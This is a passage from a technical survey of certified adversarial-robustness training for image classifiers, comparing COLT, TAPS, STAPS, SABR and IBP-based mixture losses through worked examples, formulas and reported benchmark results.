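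The bounds are harder. Neuron $i$ ranges over

$$l_i=a_i-\sum_k|A_{ik}|,\qquad u_i=a_i+\sum_k|A_{ik}|,$$

and COLT needs these values at every ReLU to build the parallelogram. The absolute values apply to the finished matrix. Taking them layer by layer would discard the cancellations between neurons.

COLT estimates the sums with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If the entries of a vector $r$ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then $\sum_k A_{ik}r_k$ has the same distribution as one standard Cauchy number multiplied by $\sum_k|A_{ik}|$. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is below 1 exactly half the time, so the median absolute value of $\sum_k A_{ik}r_k$ is $\sum_k|A_{ik}|$, the sum that the bounds require. COLT passes a batch of random vectors through the layers and takes the median absolute value for each neuron. *Scaling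 provable adversarial defenses* (2018) had already used random projections to make the computation for bound-based training grow linearly with the number of hidden neurons, instead of quadratically as in earlier methods.

An estimate can be too low, however. The bounds are then too narrow, so the parallelogram may not cover the ReLU, and the region can miss values that the layer produces. COLT's training regions are therefore only approximately sound, even before the search begins.

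### What the frozen layers cannot learn

A latent adversarial example depends on the frozen layers, which determine the region's location and size. But COLT treats the region as fixed and doesn't propagate gradients back past the point it finds. Mao and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness. The later layers learn to classify spurious points correctly, but the frozen layers aren't trained to produce fewer of them.

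In the sum network, the spurious points come from two unstable ReLUs, with inputs $x$ and $-x$. Adding 1 to both inputs would make the ReLUs stable on the whole interval and the zonotope exact, but the layer would no longer compute $|x|$. Only a change to the first layer can make this shift. If that layer is frozen, training can only adjust the output layer to the existing region, for instance by putting less weight on both neurons.

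The penalty on unstable ReLUs trains layers for precise bound propagation before they are frozen, so Mao and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the frozen part is never trained specifically for this. According to De Palma and colleagues, the penalty's gradient reaches only layer $j+1$, so each layer that COLT later freezes is directly trained for tighter bounds during one stage. Fan and Li likewise see COLT's regularisers as its way of turning a low latent loss into certified robustness. But the penalty depends only on the area of each parallelogram, not on how much the unstable ReLU affects the classification. COLT also can't change a frozen layer that turns out, in a later stage, to cause harmful spurious points. Correcting this requires a gradient that passes through the region, so that all layers can train together.

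### Robustness after each stage

Balunovic and Vechev saved the network after each stage and ran latent attacks on each layer. In *Provable Defense*, a set of reading notes on the paper, Li (2020) reports that the network became robust at progressively deeper layers, and that deeper layers always seemed less robust than shallower ones. The ordering of the maxima above predicts the second pattern, at least for searches that come close to the maximum.

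Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on their own COLT network at $\varepsilon=2/255$. They attacked the region after the third layer with 150 steps of PGD and certified the network after each stage.

| After stage | Region searched in that stage | Accuracy under latent attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation ball | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | After layer 1 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| 3 | After layer 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% |
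| 4 | After layer 3 | 62.1% | 59.6% |

Both measures rise at every stage, with most of the gain in the second and third. The gap between them shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 2.5. This is good evidence that training on latent adversarial examples made the network easier to certify, but it comes from a single network. Xu and colleagues also give the final certified accuracy as 58.6% in another comparison.

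It is weaker evidence that the latent examples were necessary. Xu and colleagues also tested a variant of COLT that penalizes differences between the network's class probabilities at the clean image and at the adversarial point, mostly for images the network gets wrong. After the first stage, which uses no latent search, the variant already had a certified accuracy of 54.1%, against COLT's 40.0%. The later stages raised this to 62.8%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 19.6 for COLT. The variant's final natural accuracy was lower, at 77.7% against COLT's 80.0%.

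De Palma and colleagues removed the latent search. Their method, IBP-R, attacks only the input, over a ball about twice as wide as the one to be certified, and penalises unstable ReLUs in all layers at once using IBP bounds. At $\varepsilon=2/255$ it matched COLT's certified accuracy in less than a third of the training time, and at $8/255$ its certified accuracy was about one point lower. So some of COLT's success probably comes from its larger radii and stability penalty, though none of these experiments separates their effect from that of the latent examples.

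### Two days to train and several to certify

Mao and colleagues report a training time of almost two days for a four-layer network. De Palma and colleagues measured about 48 hours for the original code on the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks. They then rewrote COLT in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, which cut the time to about eight and a half hours. Much of the slowness therefore came from the original code, but the method itself still requires a lot of computation. The number of stages grows with the number of layers. For each batch, the program must calculate new zonotopes even though the frozen weights haven't changed, because the region depends on the image and training randomly crops and flips the images. It then runs a multi-step search, and while $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, it also searches the previous region.

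Training in stages takes more tuning, because each stage can have its own training radius, learning rate and penalty weight. The effects of a poor choice in an early stage remain in the frozen layers.

Certification needs a separate step because training only lowers the loss at points the search finds, and it leaves the bounds on the whole network too loose for a method that uses little compute to prove much. Balunovic and Vechev therefore certified with mixed-integer programming, and Xu and colleagues copied their procedure. For each image, the procedure first tries linear relaxations alone. If they fail, it encodes the last layer exactly. If that fails too, it also uses binary variables to encode up to 50 of the ReLUs after the last convolutional layer. It relaxes the remaining ReLUs with triangles, which have half the area of the zonotope's parallelograms.

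This exactness takes time. In the instructions published with its code, SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), lists Gurobi, a commercial solver, as a requirement and warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days. De Palma and colleagues later checked their own COLT networks with branch and bound, allowing up to half an hour per image. They certified 61.9% of test images at $\varepsilon=2/255$, slightly more than in the original experiments, and thought the stronger verifier was the likely reason.

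## How can the whole network be trained through such points at once?

Mao and colleagues introduced TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), which trains every layer at once by passing a gradient from each latent adversarial example back to the bounds of the region where the search found it. Like COLT, TAPS cuts the network in two and searches a relaxed region at the cut. But it uses an IBP box instead of COLT's zonotope, keeps the cut at the same layer throughout training, and freezes no layers.

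### A box for the first part, a search for the second

IBP gives every activation $h_i$ at the cut a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$, and PGD then searches the box these bounds define. The main experiments use a convolutional network with six ReLU layers, and by default the second part contains only the last of them.

The looseness of IBP bounds grows exponentially with depth, so replacing the bounds on the last layers with a search can remove a lot of error. Adding a layer to the sum network shows how. Its hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and one of them is always zero. Now let

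$$k_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2),\qquad k_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-h_1),\qquad g=k_1+k_2-1.5.$$

The true maximum of $g$ is still −0.5. IBP bounds both $k_1$ and $k_2$ by 1, and therefore $g$ by +0.5. A search in the box of $h$ values pushes $h_1$ and $h_2$ apart, ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and returns the correct value, −0.5.

In this example, all of IBP's error arises in the second part. When the box at the cut already contains harmful spurious points, TAPS relies on the partial cancellation described earlier, in which a search that stops short of the maximum offsets some of the excess.

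If the second part has no ReLUs, it is linear, so the search ends at the corner of the box that determines the IBP bound, and TAPS reduces to IBP training.

### The missing gradient

Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the second part's weights and the found point $\hat h$. It has no obvious way to continue into the first part, because $\hat h$ comes from a random start followed by a series of steps and clips. The first part's weights influence $\hat h$ through the bounds $l$ and $u$, so training them requires an estimate of how $\hat h$ would change if the bounds changed. Mao and colleagues estimate this with a rule they call the gradient connector.

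They first assume that a neuron's bounds affect only that neuron's entry in $\hat h$. This is true for a single PGD step, apart from any effect on the starting point, because the step moves each activation up or down according to the sign of its own gradient and clips it to its own bounds. Over several steps, a change in one neuron can alter the gradient at another, so the assumption is only approximate.

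When clipping leaves a coordinate on its lower bound, the coordinate moves with that bound, so its derivative with respect to the bound is 1. For a coordinate in the interior, the derivative is 0. This "binary connector" therefore passes no gradient for interior coordinates, which are common. The derivative can also change abruptly. If the loss peaks exactly on the lower bound, extending the box slightly past the peak switches the derivative from 1 to 0.

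A smooth function has zero gradient at an interior peak, so there would be nothing to pass back through that point. But the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so a peak can lie where two linear pieces meet, with a non-zero slope on each side. A search can also run out of steps before it reaches a peak.

A "linear connector" instead treats the found point as if it kept its relative position while the box stretched. A point a quarter of the way up passes three quarters of its gradient to the lower bound and one quarter to the upper. The trouble here is that a point very close to one bound still influences the other. TAPS uses a compromise, the rectified linear connector:

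$$\frac{\partial \hat h_i}{\partial l_i}=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\hat h_i-l_i}{c\,(u_i-l_i)}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial \hat h_i}{\partial u_i}=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{u_i-\hat h_i}{c\,(u_i-l_i)}\Big).$$

The constant $c$ sets how far into the box a bound's influence reaches. The connector is linear when $c=1$ and approaches the binary connector as $c$ goes to 0.

For example, a neuron might have bounds 0 and 4, and the search might end at 1, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is −0.8. The loss therefore rises as the activation falls towards the lower bound. With $c=0.5$, the derivative for the lower bound is $1-1/(0.5\times4)=0.5$, and for the upper bound it is $\max(0,\,1-3/2)=0$. Multiplying these by −0.8 gives the lower bound a gradient of −0.4 and the upper bound a gradient of 0. A gradient-descent update to the first part tends to raise the lower bound, which narrows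 the box on the side where the loss rises.

The linear connector would pass a gradient of −0.6 to the lower bound and −0.2 to the upper bound. The update would then tend to raise the upper bound too, needlessly widening the box at the far end. The table gives the derivatives for the lower and upper bounds, in that order, at five positions in the same box.

| Found point | Binary | $c=0.5$ | Linear ($c=1$) |
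|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

When $c$ is below 0.5, points in a band in the middle of the box pass no gradient to either bound, and when $c$ is above 0.5, points in such a band pass a gradient to both. At exactly 0.5, every point except the midpoint passes a gradient to only one bound. Mao and colleagues also tested several values of $c$ in training, and the share of images on which the network withstood the latent attacks was highest at $c=0.5$. The binary connector did poorly on both this measure and natural accuracy.

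If a neuron's two bounds coincide, the formula divides by zero, so TAPS sets both derivatives to 0.5. These add up to the full gradient, as if the activation had passed straight through. ADA Research gets the same result in CTRAIN, a separate implementation, by putting a small minimum on both the numerator and the denominator.

In the original sum network, with $g=h_1+h_2-1.5$, the search ends at (1, 1), so each upper bound receives the full gradient. Each upper bound equals the absolute value of that neuron's weight plus its bias, and gradient descent lowers both terms. With a step size of 0.1 on the first layer alone, the value of $g$ at the corner drops from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.03, then to −0.18. After these three updates, IBP can prove the network robust. COLT could not make these updates with the first layer frozen.

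### One search for each wrong class

Call a wrong class's score minus the right class's score its lead. A positive lead means a misclassification. Ordinary PGD looks for one point that maximises the cross-entropy loss over all the leads together. TAPS runs a separate search for the largest lead of each wrong class, which Mao and colleagues call multi-estimator PGD, and then combines the results:

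$$L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}\exp\big(\max_{\hat h\in[l,u]}\,[f(\hat h)_i-f(\hat h)_y]\big)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the second part of the network and each maximum stands for the best value its search finds.

The reason is the mismatch described earlier, in which the point with the highest loss is one the network classifies correctly. A single search returns that point, so misclassified points elsewhere contribute nothing to training. In the earlier example, the two wrong classes had leads of −0.1 and −0.1 at one point and 0.2 and −3 at another. Separate searches return leads of 0.2 and −0.1 and a combined loss of

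$$\ln(1+e^{0.2}+e^{-0.1})\approx1.14.$$

This is higher than the loss at either point, and there may be no single point that attains it. IBP makes the same pessimistic assumption when it gives every wrong class its highest possible score at once. In exchange, the loss now responds directly to any positive lead the searches find.

Mao and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, with the cut at three different positions.

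| ReLU layers in the second part | Certified accuracy, single search | Certified accuracy, one per class | Natural accuracy, single search | Natural accuracy, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 93.62% | 31.47% | 97.94% |
| 3 | 92.91% | 93.03% | 98.56% | 98.63% |
| 6 | 92.41% | 92.70% | 98.88% | 98.88% |

With one ReLU layer in the second part, single-search training reproducibly collapsed, with a natural accuracy of 31.47% in its last pass through the data. This collapse is the strongest evidence for separate searches. At the other two positions, separate searches raised certified accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.29 percentage points.

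Separate searches cost more as the number of classes grows. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, estimate the cost per batch as

$$2t+K(M+1)(T-t).$$

Here $T$ is the time for one ordinary training step on the whole network, $t$ is the first part's share of that time, $K$ is the number of classes and $M$ is the number of attack steps. With ten classes, 20 attack steps and a second part that takes 5% of the time, a batch takes about as long as 12 ordinary steps. If the second part takes half the time, a batch takes as long as 106 ordinary steps. The searches run only through the second part, so a late cut keeps their running time manageable.

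### Multiplying by the IBP loss

A network can withstand latent attacks and still be too hard for a verifier. The full training loss is therefore a product,

$$L=L_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\cdot L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where the second factor continues the IBP calculation to the output. Without it, certified accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ was only 17.5% on the images the verifier got through in two days.

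Mao and colleagues interpret the product as an "or", meaning that each image should pass either the TAPS test or the IBP test. The idea comes from DL2, a system for training networks on logical conditions. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 represents a true statement by zero and a false one by a positive number. It therefore translates "and" into a sum and "or" into a product, which is zero if either factor is zero. For TAPS the logic is approximate, because cross-entropy only approaches zero.

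The product also sets how much each loss matters during training. By the product rule, the gradient of each factor is multiplied by the value of the other. If the TAPS loss is 0.1 and the IBP loss is 2, the TAPS gradient has weight 2 and the IBP gradient has weight 0.1. The TAPS loss can't exceed the IBP loss, because a search inside the box can't find a lead above IBP's bound, so the TAPS gradient always has at least as much weight as the IBP gradient. By default, Mao and colleagues then favour the TAPS gradient by a further factor of five. In ADA Research's code, the corresponding step rescales the gradient of the TAPS loss before the multiplication.

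The "or" interpretation is weaker in practice because TAPS averages each loss over the whole batch before multiplying, so the choice between the two tests no longer applies image by image. Mao and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and doesn't increase its variance, assuming that a loss's value and its gradient are independent. That assumption is doubtful for cross-entropy because, with two classes, the gradient with respect to the lead has magnitude $1-e^{-L}$, so images with small losses also have small gradients.

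TAPS starts using this loss only once the perturbation radius has grown from zero to its target. Until then, it uses only the IBP loss and a regulariser that stabilises the boxes and ReLUs, so the latent searches start on a network already trained with IBP. This first phase takes 20 of the 70 epochs on MNIST and 80 of the 160 on CIFAR-10.

### Measured errors

Mao and colleagues checked whether the errors cancel by comparing four estimates with exact values from mixed-integer programming. They trained small three-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with IBP, TAPS and SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked input. For every test image on each network, they estimated the largest lead of any wrong class using IBP, SABR, TAPS, and PGD with 50 steps and three restarts.

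The TAPS estimates had the smallest average error, average absolute error and variance, whichever method had trained the network. The absolute error matters because large errors in opposite directions could average out to nearly zero.

In a related comparison of the three training methods, SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. SABR's errors also varied a lot from image to image, while TAPS's were concentrated near zero.

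This is direct evidence that TAPS estimates the worst case well on these networks. It doesn't show the same for the larger network in the main experiments, where the box passes through more layers and exact values are much harder to compute.

### Training with weak attacks

A stronger search finds higher losses, so it should make training more conservative. Mao and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps and random starts on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and then certified the resulting networks.

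| Attack steps | Certified accuracy, 1 start | Certified accuracy, 3 starts | Natural accuracy, 1 start | Natural accuracy, 3 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.36% | 93.47% | 98.22% | 98.22% |
| 5 | 93.15% | 93.55% | 97.90% | 97.90% |
| 20 | 93.62% | 93.52% | 97.94% | 97.99% |
| 100 | 93.46% | 93.55% | 97.94% | 97.99% |

Training with a single attack step from a single start reached a certified accuracy of 93.36%, slightly above the 93.15% that IBP training reached in the same set of experiments. Mao and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks slightly raise certified accuracy and slightly lower natural accuracy. The drop in natural accuracy is visible between one step and five, but the rise in certified accuracy is hard to see. With one start, certified accuracy fell at five steps, rose at 20 and fell again at 100. The whole range of certified accuracy is 0.47 percentage points,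 or 47 test images.

Weak attacks probably suffice because training leaves the network close to linear within the box. For a linear function, the sign of the gradient points to the best corner, so further steps add nothing. *CTBENCH* gives some support for this. In a TAPS-trained CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon=2/255$, sampling found 1.00% of neurons unstable, and IBP gave an upper bound of 1.68%.

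The result concerns attacks used in training. It is no reason to test the finished network with a single-step attack.

### Latent accuracy as a proxy

Certifying every candidate network would take too long, so Mao and colleagues chose between them by latent accuracy, the share of images for which the second part classifies all the latent adversarial examples correctly. They compared it with the slower measures on all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

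| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with certified accuracy | 0.914 | 0.997 |
| Correlation with adversarial accuracy | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Latent minus certified accuracy, mean | +1.22 points | +0.28 points |
| Latent minus adversarial accuracy, mean | +0.33 points | −0.40 points |

These figures show that latent accuracy is a useful proxy, but the correlations exaggerate how well it separates similar networks. They seem to pool models trained for different radii, and those models have very different accuracies. In the experiments on where to cut the CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was between 56% and 62% at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and between 33% and 35% at $8/255$. Any measure that distinguished the two groups would show a high correlation.

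Within a single setting, latent accuracy can be a misleading proxy for certified accuracy. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, moving the cut so that the second part had six ReLU layers instead of one raised latent accuracy from 93.7% to 97.3% but lowered certified accuracy from 93.62% to 92.70%. Choosing the cut by latent accuracy would have selected the network with the lowest certified accuracy of the six networks.

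That last network also shows that passing the latent test does not prove robustness. Attacks found real adversarial examples for 4.89% of the test images, but the latent searches found errors for only 2.7%. If both figures cover the same images, the latent searches missed real failures on at least 2% of them.

The opposite mistake, underestimating robustness, can be much larger. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon=2/255$ with all six ReLU layers in the second part, then ran the latent test with only the last ReLU layer in that part. Latent accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 62.8% at the cut used in training, although a verifier had proved the network robust on 61.11% of images. Most of the extra failures must come from spurious points, because the box had passed through five ReLU layers that TAPS had not trained for tight bounds at the later cut.

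### Combining TAPS with a smaller input region

TAPS still passes the full perturbation ball through the first part by IBP, so it reduces over-regularisation only in the later layers. SABR starts with a smaller box, but the bounds still loosen through every layer. Mao and colleagues argue that SABR must therefore compromise between constraining the early layers too little and the later layers too much.

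STAPS combines SABR and TAPS. Like SABR, it first attacks the whole network at the input and places a small box around the point it finds. It then passes that box through the first part of the network by IBP and runs the TAPS searches on the second part. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes STAPS as identical to TAPS except for the input region. The small box also replaces the full ball in the IBP factor of the loss.

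To test the argument about later layers, Mao and colleagues measured how far IBP's bounds on the second part exceeded the values the search found. The gap was larger in networks trained with TAPS, and especially with STAPS, than in those trained with SABR. A larger gap means that training did less to make IBP accurate on the later layers, so SABR does seem to constrain them more.

A perfect search of the TAPS box would give a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. The smaller STAPS box can leave out reachable activations, so even a perfect search of it could miss a real failure.

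## What changes when the region is drawn around the attack point?

Müller and colleagues introduced the method of searching for a bad input first, then enclosing what the network could output for inputs close to it, in SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). COLT and TAPS use the opposite order. Drawing the region around the attack point makes training simpler, because the search runs over real inputs and no gradient has to pass back through the point it finds, but the loss ignores the rest of the perturbation ball. SABR also supplies the small input box in STAPS.

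### A small box, moved to fit

For each training image, SABR takes four steps:

1. Run PGD on the whole network, usually for eight steps, to find a bad input $x_{adv}$.
2. Set the radius of the small box to $\tau=\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Place the centre $x'$ of the box at $x_{adv}$, but clip every coordinate to within $\varepsilon-\tau$ of the original image.
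4. Pass the box through the network by IBP, compute the cross-entropy loss from the resulting bounds, and update all layers.

Clipping the centre keeps the box inside the perturbation ball. For example, if $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $\lambda=0.7$, then $\tau=5.6/255$. If the attack raised a pixel by the full 8/255, clipping moves the centre back to +2.4/255, and the box spans perturbations from −3.2/255 to +8/255. Clipping never moves a coordinate by more than $\tau$, so the box always contains $x_{adv}$.

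The box consists of pixel values, which training treats as fixed. Every step after the box is ordinary IBP, and the gradient reaches every layer without a connector like the one in TAPS.

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the point $x_{adv}$ and SABR becomes adversarial training. At $\lambda=1$, clipping moves the box's centre back to the original image wherever the attack ended, so the box fills the ball and SABR becomes IBP training. Müller and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and $\lambda=0.7$ at $8/255$.

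### Why a smaller box gives no bound

IBP on the small box gives a sound bound only for the inputs in that box. In the version of the sum network where $h_2$ has half its weight, $g=h_1+0.5h_2-1.5$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The true maximum of $g$ is −0.5, at $x=1$, but an attack that starts at a negative $x$ gets stuck at $x=-1$.

| $\lambda$ | Bound on $g$ if the attack ends at −1 | Bound on $g$ if the attack ends at 1 |
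|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack succeeds, every value in the table is at least the true maximum. When it gets stuck, the first two values are below it. At $\lambda=0.8$ the box runs only from −1 to 0.6 and still leaves out the worst input, but the value is high enough because the looseness of IBP happens to make up for the missing part of the ball.

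The error is more harmful in the threshold network, where $g=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-0.9)-0.2$. The gradient is zero at $x=0$, so an attack that starts there does not move. Even with $\lambda=0.95$, the box reaches only $x=0.95$, which gives a bound on $g$ of −0.05 and a loss of 0.67. This loss is below $\ln 2$, even though the network misclassifies $x=1$. A low SABR loss therefore does not certify robustness for any $\lambda$ below 1.

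On images, the small box leaves out almost all of the ball's volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at $\lambda=0.7$ the box covers $0.7^{3072}$ of the volume, or about $10^{-476}$. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because for a linear classifier with two classes, PGD would reach the worst corner of the ball, the clipped box would share that corner, and the SABR loss would be exact. How much the omission matters depends on how far the network departs from this case.

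Müller and colleagues compared worst-case estimates from SABR, IBP and a 50-step PGD attack with exact values from mixed-integer programming. They used 100 test images at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two small MNIST networks, one trained with IBP and one with SABR at $\lambda=0.1$. SABR's estimates were the closest on average, but they often fell short of the true worst case, so they are not upper bounds.

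On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, the method also "shrinks" the bounds. If the input to an unstable ReLU can reach $u$, the ReLU's output can be anything from 0 to $u$, but training uses only the range from 0 to $0.8u$. The bounds are then no longer guaranteed even for the small box, so the loss would be unsound even at $\lambda=1$.

In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) adapt the small boxes to a different threat, a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify many images. For each image in a batch, they add the perturbations that attacks found for the *other* images and draw a small box around each result. They leave out the image's own perturbation because one that works on only a single image isn't a universal attack.

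### How much the attack matters

A small box could also sit around the original image or at a random place in the ball. Müller and colleagues tried both placements on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, with $\lambda=0.05$, and ran certification on the first 1,000 test images.

| Position of the box | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
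| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| One-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| PGD attack | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD attack, without clipping | 80.0% | 61.9% |

Using an attack to position the box more than doubles certified accuracy, and a one-step attack gives most of that gain. Clipping the box to the ball makes little difference. Unclipped boxes, which extend outside the ball, did slightly better, by nine images.

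De Palma and colleagues went further and ran SABR's attack over a radius of 4.2/255 for a target of 2/255, with $\lambda=0.01$, so the small box could lie entirely outside the ball they wanted to certify. The resulting network had slightly higher natural and certified accuracy than the original SABR network. This result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation that SABR works because its box contains the worst permitted inputs. Both experiments fit a more modest explanation, that the attack makes the network robust and the box pushes it towards tight bounds by a small, adjustable amount.

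### Mixing the attack with the bound

If that is right, training could use the attack point and the IBP bound on the full ball separately and mix the results, without drawing a box around the attack point. De Palma and colleagues proposed three ways to do this.

A wrong class's lead is its score minus the right class's score. For wrong class $i$, $m_i$ is the lead at the attack point and $M_i$ is the IBP upper bound on the lead over the whole ball. The attack loss $L_{adv}$ and the IBP loss $L_{IBP}$ are the cross-entropies computed from the $m_i$ and the $M_i$, respectively.

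With a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the three mixtures are

$$L_{CC}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{(1-\alpha)m_i+\alpha M_i}\Big),$$

$$L_{MTL}=(1-\alpha)L_{adv}+\alpha L_{IBP},$$

$$L_{Exp}=L_{adv}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{IBP}^{\,\alpha}.$$

CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the network's outputs before computing the loss. MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") takes a weighted average of the two losses. Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which puts the weights in the exponents. It resembles the product of losses in TAPS, but the search for adversarial points runs on the input.

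Fan and Li had already used the MTL-IBP loss with $\alpha=0.5$ as a baseline, in a layer-by-layer scheme similar to COLT. De Palma and colleagues instead train all layers together, keep $\alpha$ constant and tune it for each setting.

They call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ *expressive* if it meets these conditions:

- $L_{adv}\le L_\alpha\le L_{IBP}$ for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.
- $L_\alpha$ is continuous in $\alpha$ and increases with it.
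- $L_0=L_{adv}$ and $L_1=L_{IBP}$.

All three mixtures are expressive. SABR is also expressive, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$, because each box contains all the smaller boxes for the same attack point, and IBP bounds can only loosen as the box grows.

The first condition need not hold in one of their settings. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, they ran the attack over a radius of 4.2/255 but calculated the IBP bound for 2/255. The attack point can then lie outside the 2/255 ball, where its loss may exceed the worst-case loss within the ball and even the IBP loss.

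### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, and the attack ends at a point where the wrong class's lead is −2. The IBP bound on the lead is 3. The true maximum is 0.2, so the network is vulnerable and the attack has missed the failure. The attack loss is 0.127, the IBP loss is 3.049 and the worst-case loss is 0.798.

| | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | Smallest $\alpha$ that reaches the worst-case loss |
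|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.201 | 0.974 | 0.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.419 | 1.588 | 0.23 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.174 | 0.622 | 0.58 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, all three mixtures are below both the worst-case loss and $\ln 2$, as if the network were safe. At $\alpha=0.5$, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are above the worst-case loss, but Exp-IBP is still below both it and $\ln 2$.

MTL-IBP gives the highest value in both columns, and De Palma and colleagues prove that it is never below the other two for the same $\alpha$. It also trains the network more strongly to lower the IBP bound. At $\alpha=0.1$, raising the bound $M$ slightly raises the MTL-IBP loss about five times as much as the CC-IBP loss and 17 times as much as the Exp-IBP loss. The CC-IBP loss rises less because the attack point's lead of −2 pulls the mixed lead down to −1.5, where cross-entropy is fairly flat.

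This helps explain the values of the weight $\alpha$ that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, which were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. The same $\alpha$ means something different in each formula. At $8/255$ they used 0.5 for all three.

### When a mixture is still an upper bound

The IBP loss alone is sound. Averaging it with a smaller attack loss pulls it down, possibly below the worst-case loss $L^*$. For MTL-IBP, rearranging the formula shows that the mixture is an upper bound exactly when

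$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{L^*-L_{adv}}{L_{IBP}-L_{adv}},$$

provided the two losses differ. The fraction is 0 if the attack found the worst input, and any $\alpha$ will do. It is 1 if the IBP bound is exact, and then any smaller $\alpha$ gives too low a value. A tighter bound therefore makes the mixture *more* likely to underestimate the worst case. The threshold also depends on $L^*$, which training can't calculate, and it varies from image to image while $\alpha$ stays the same.

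MTL-IBP's unsoundness is partly a matter of scale, however. Dividing the loss by $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{L_{MTL}}{\alpha}=L_{IBP}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}L_{adv}.$$

Cross-entropy is never negative, so the MTL-IBP loss divided by $\alpha$ is at least $L_{IBP}$, which makes it a sound upper bound for every $\alpha$ above 0. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which weights minimise the loss. An MTL-IBP loss below $\alpha\ln 2$ proves an image safe, because the IBP loss must then be below $\ln 2$.

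In practice, the loss is often too high for this proof to apply. With $\alpha=0.004$, it would have to be below 0.0028. De Palma and colleagues report that IBP certified 0.00% of test images for the CIFAR-10 network they trained with that weight, so none of those images met the condition.

CC-IBP and Exp-IBP have no similar threshold, because a low enough lead (in CC-IBP) or loss (in Exp-IBP) at the attack point can offset any IBP bound. Rescaling doesn't give SABR a threshold either, since for $\lambda$ below 1 its loss contains no bound on the part of the ball outside its smaller region.

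Two papers from 2026 add distillation to these methods, so that the network also learns to imitate a teacher network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss with a distillation loss on the class scores and keeps the IBP loss unchanged. De Palma designs distillation losses for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, using adversarially trained networks as teachers. The distillation loss for MTL-IBP uses IBP bounds as well as attack points.

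### A penalty instead of a bound

IBP-R, which matched COLT at $\varepsilon=2/255$ without a latent search, uses IBP differently. It never calculates a loss from the bounds on the output. After a warm-up period, De Palma and colleagues minimise

$$L(x_{adv}^{+})+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_i\max(0,-l_{j,i})\max(0,u_{j,i}),$$

plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. Here $x_{adv}^{+}$ comes from an attack with a radius 1.6 to 2.1 times the target, and $l_{j,i}$ and $u_{j,i}$ are the IBP bounds on the input to neuron $i$ in layer $j$. Each term, including the factor of one half, is the area of the triangle with which many verifiers cover an unstable ReLU.

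The larger attack radius is meant to leave a safety margin, and the penalty to make that margin easy to prove. If the penalty on the hidden layers reached zero for an image, every ReLU would be stable, the network would be linear on the ball, and a zonotope would represent its outputs exactly. In one variant, IBP-R drops the penalty for images on which the attack succeeds, since there is little use in making a false robustness claim easier to prove.

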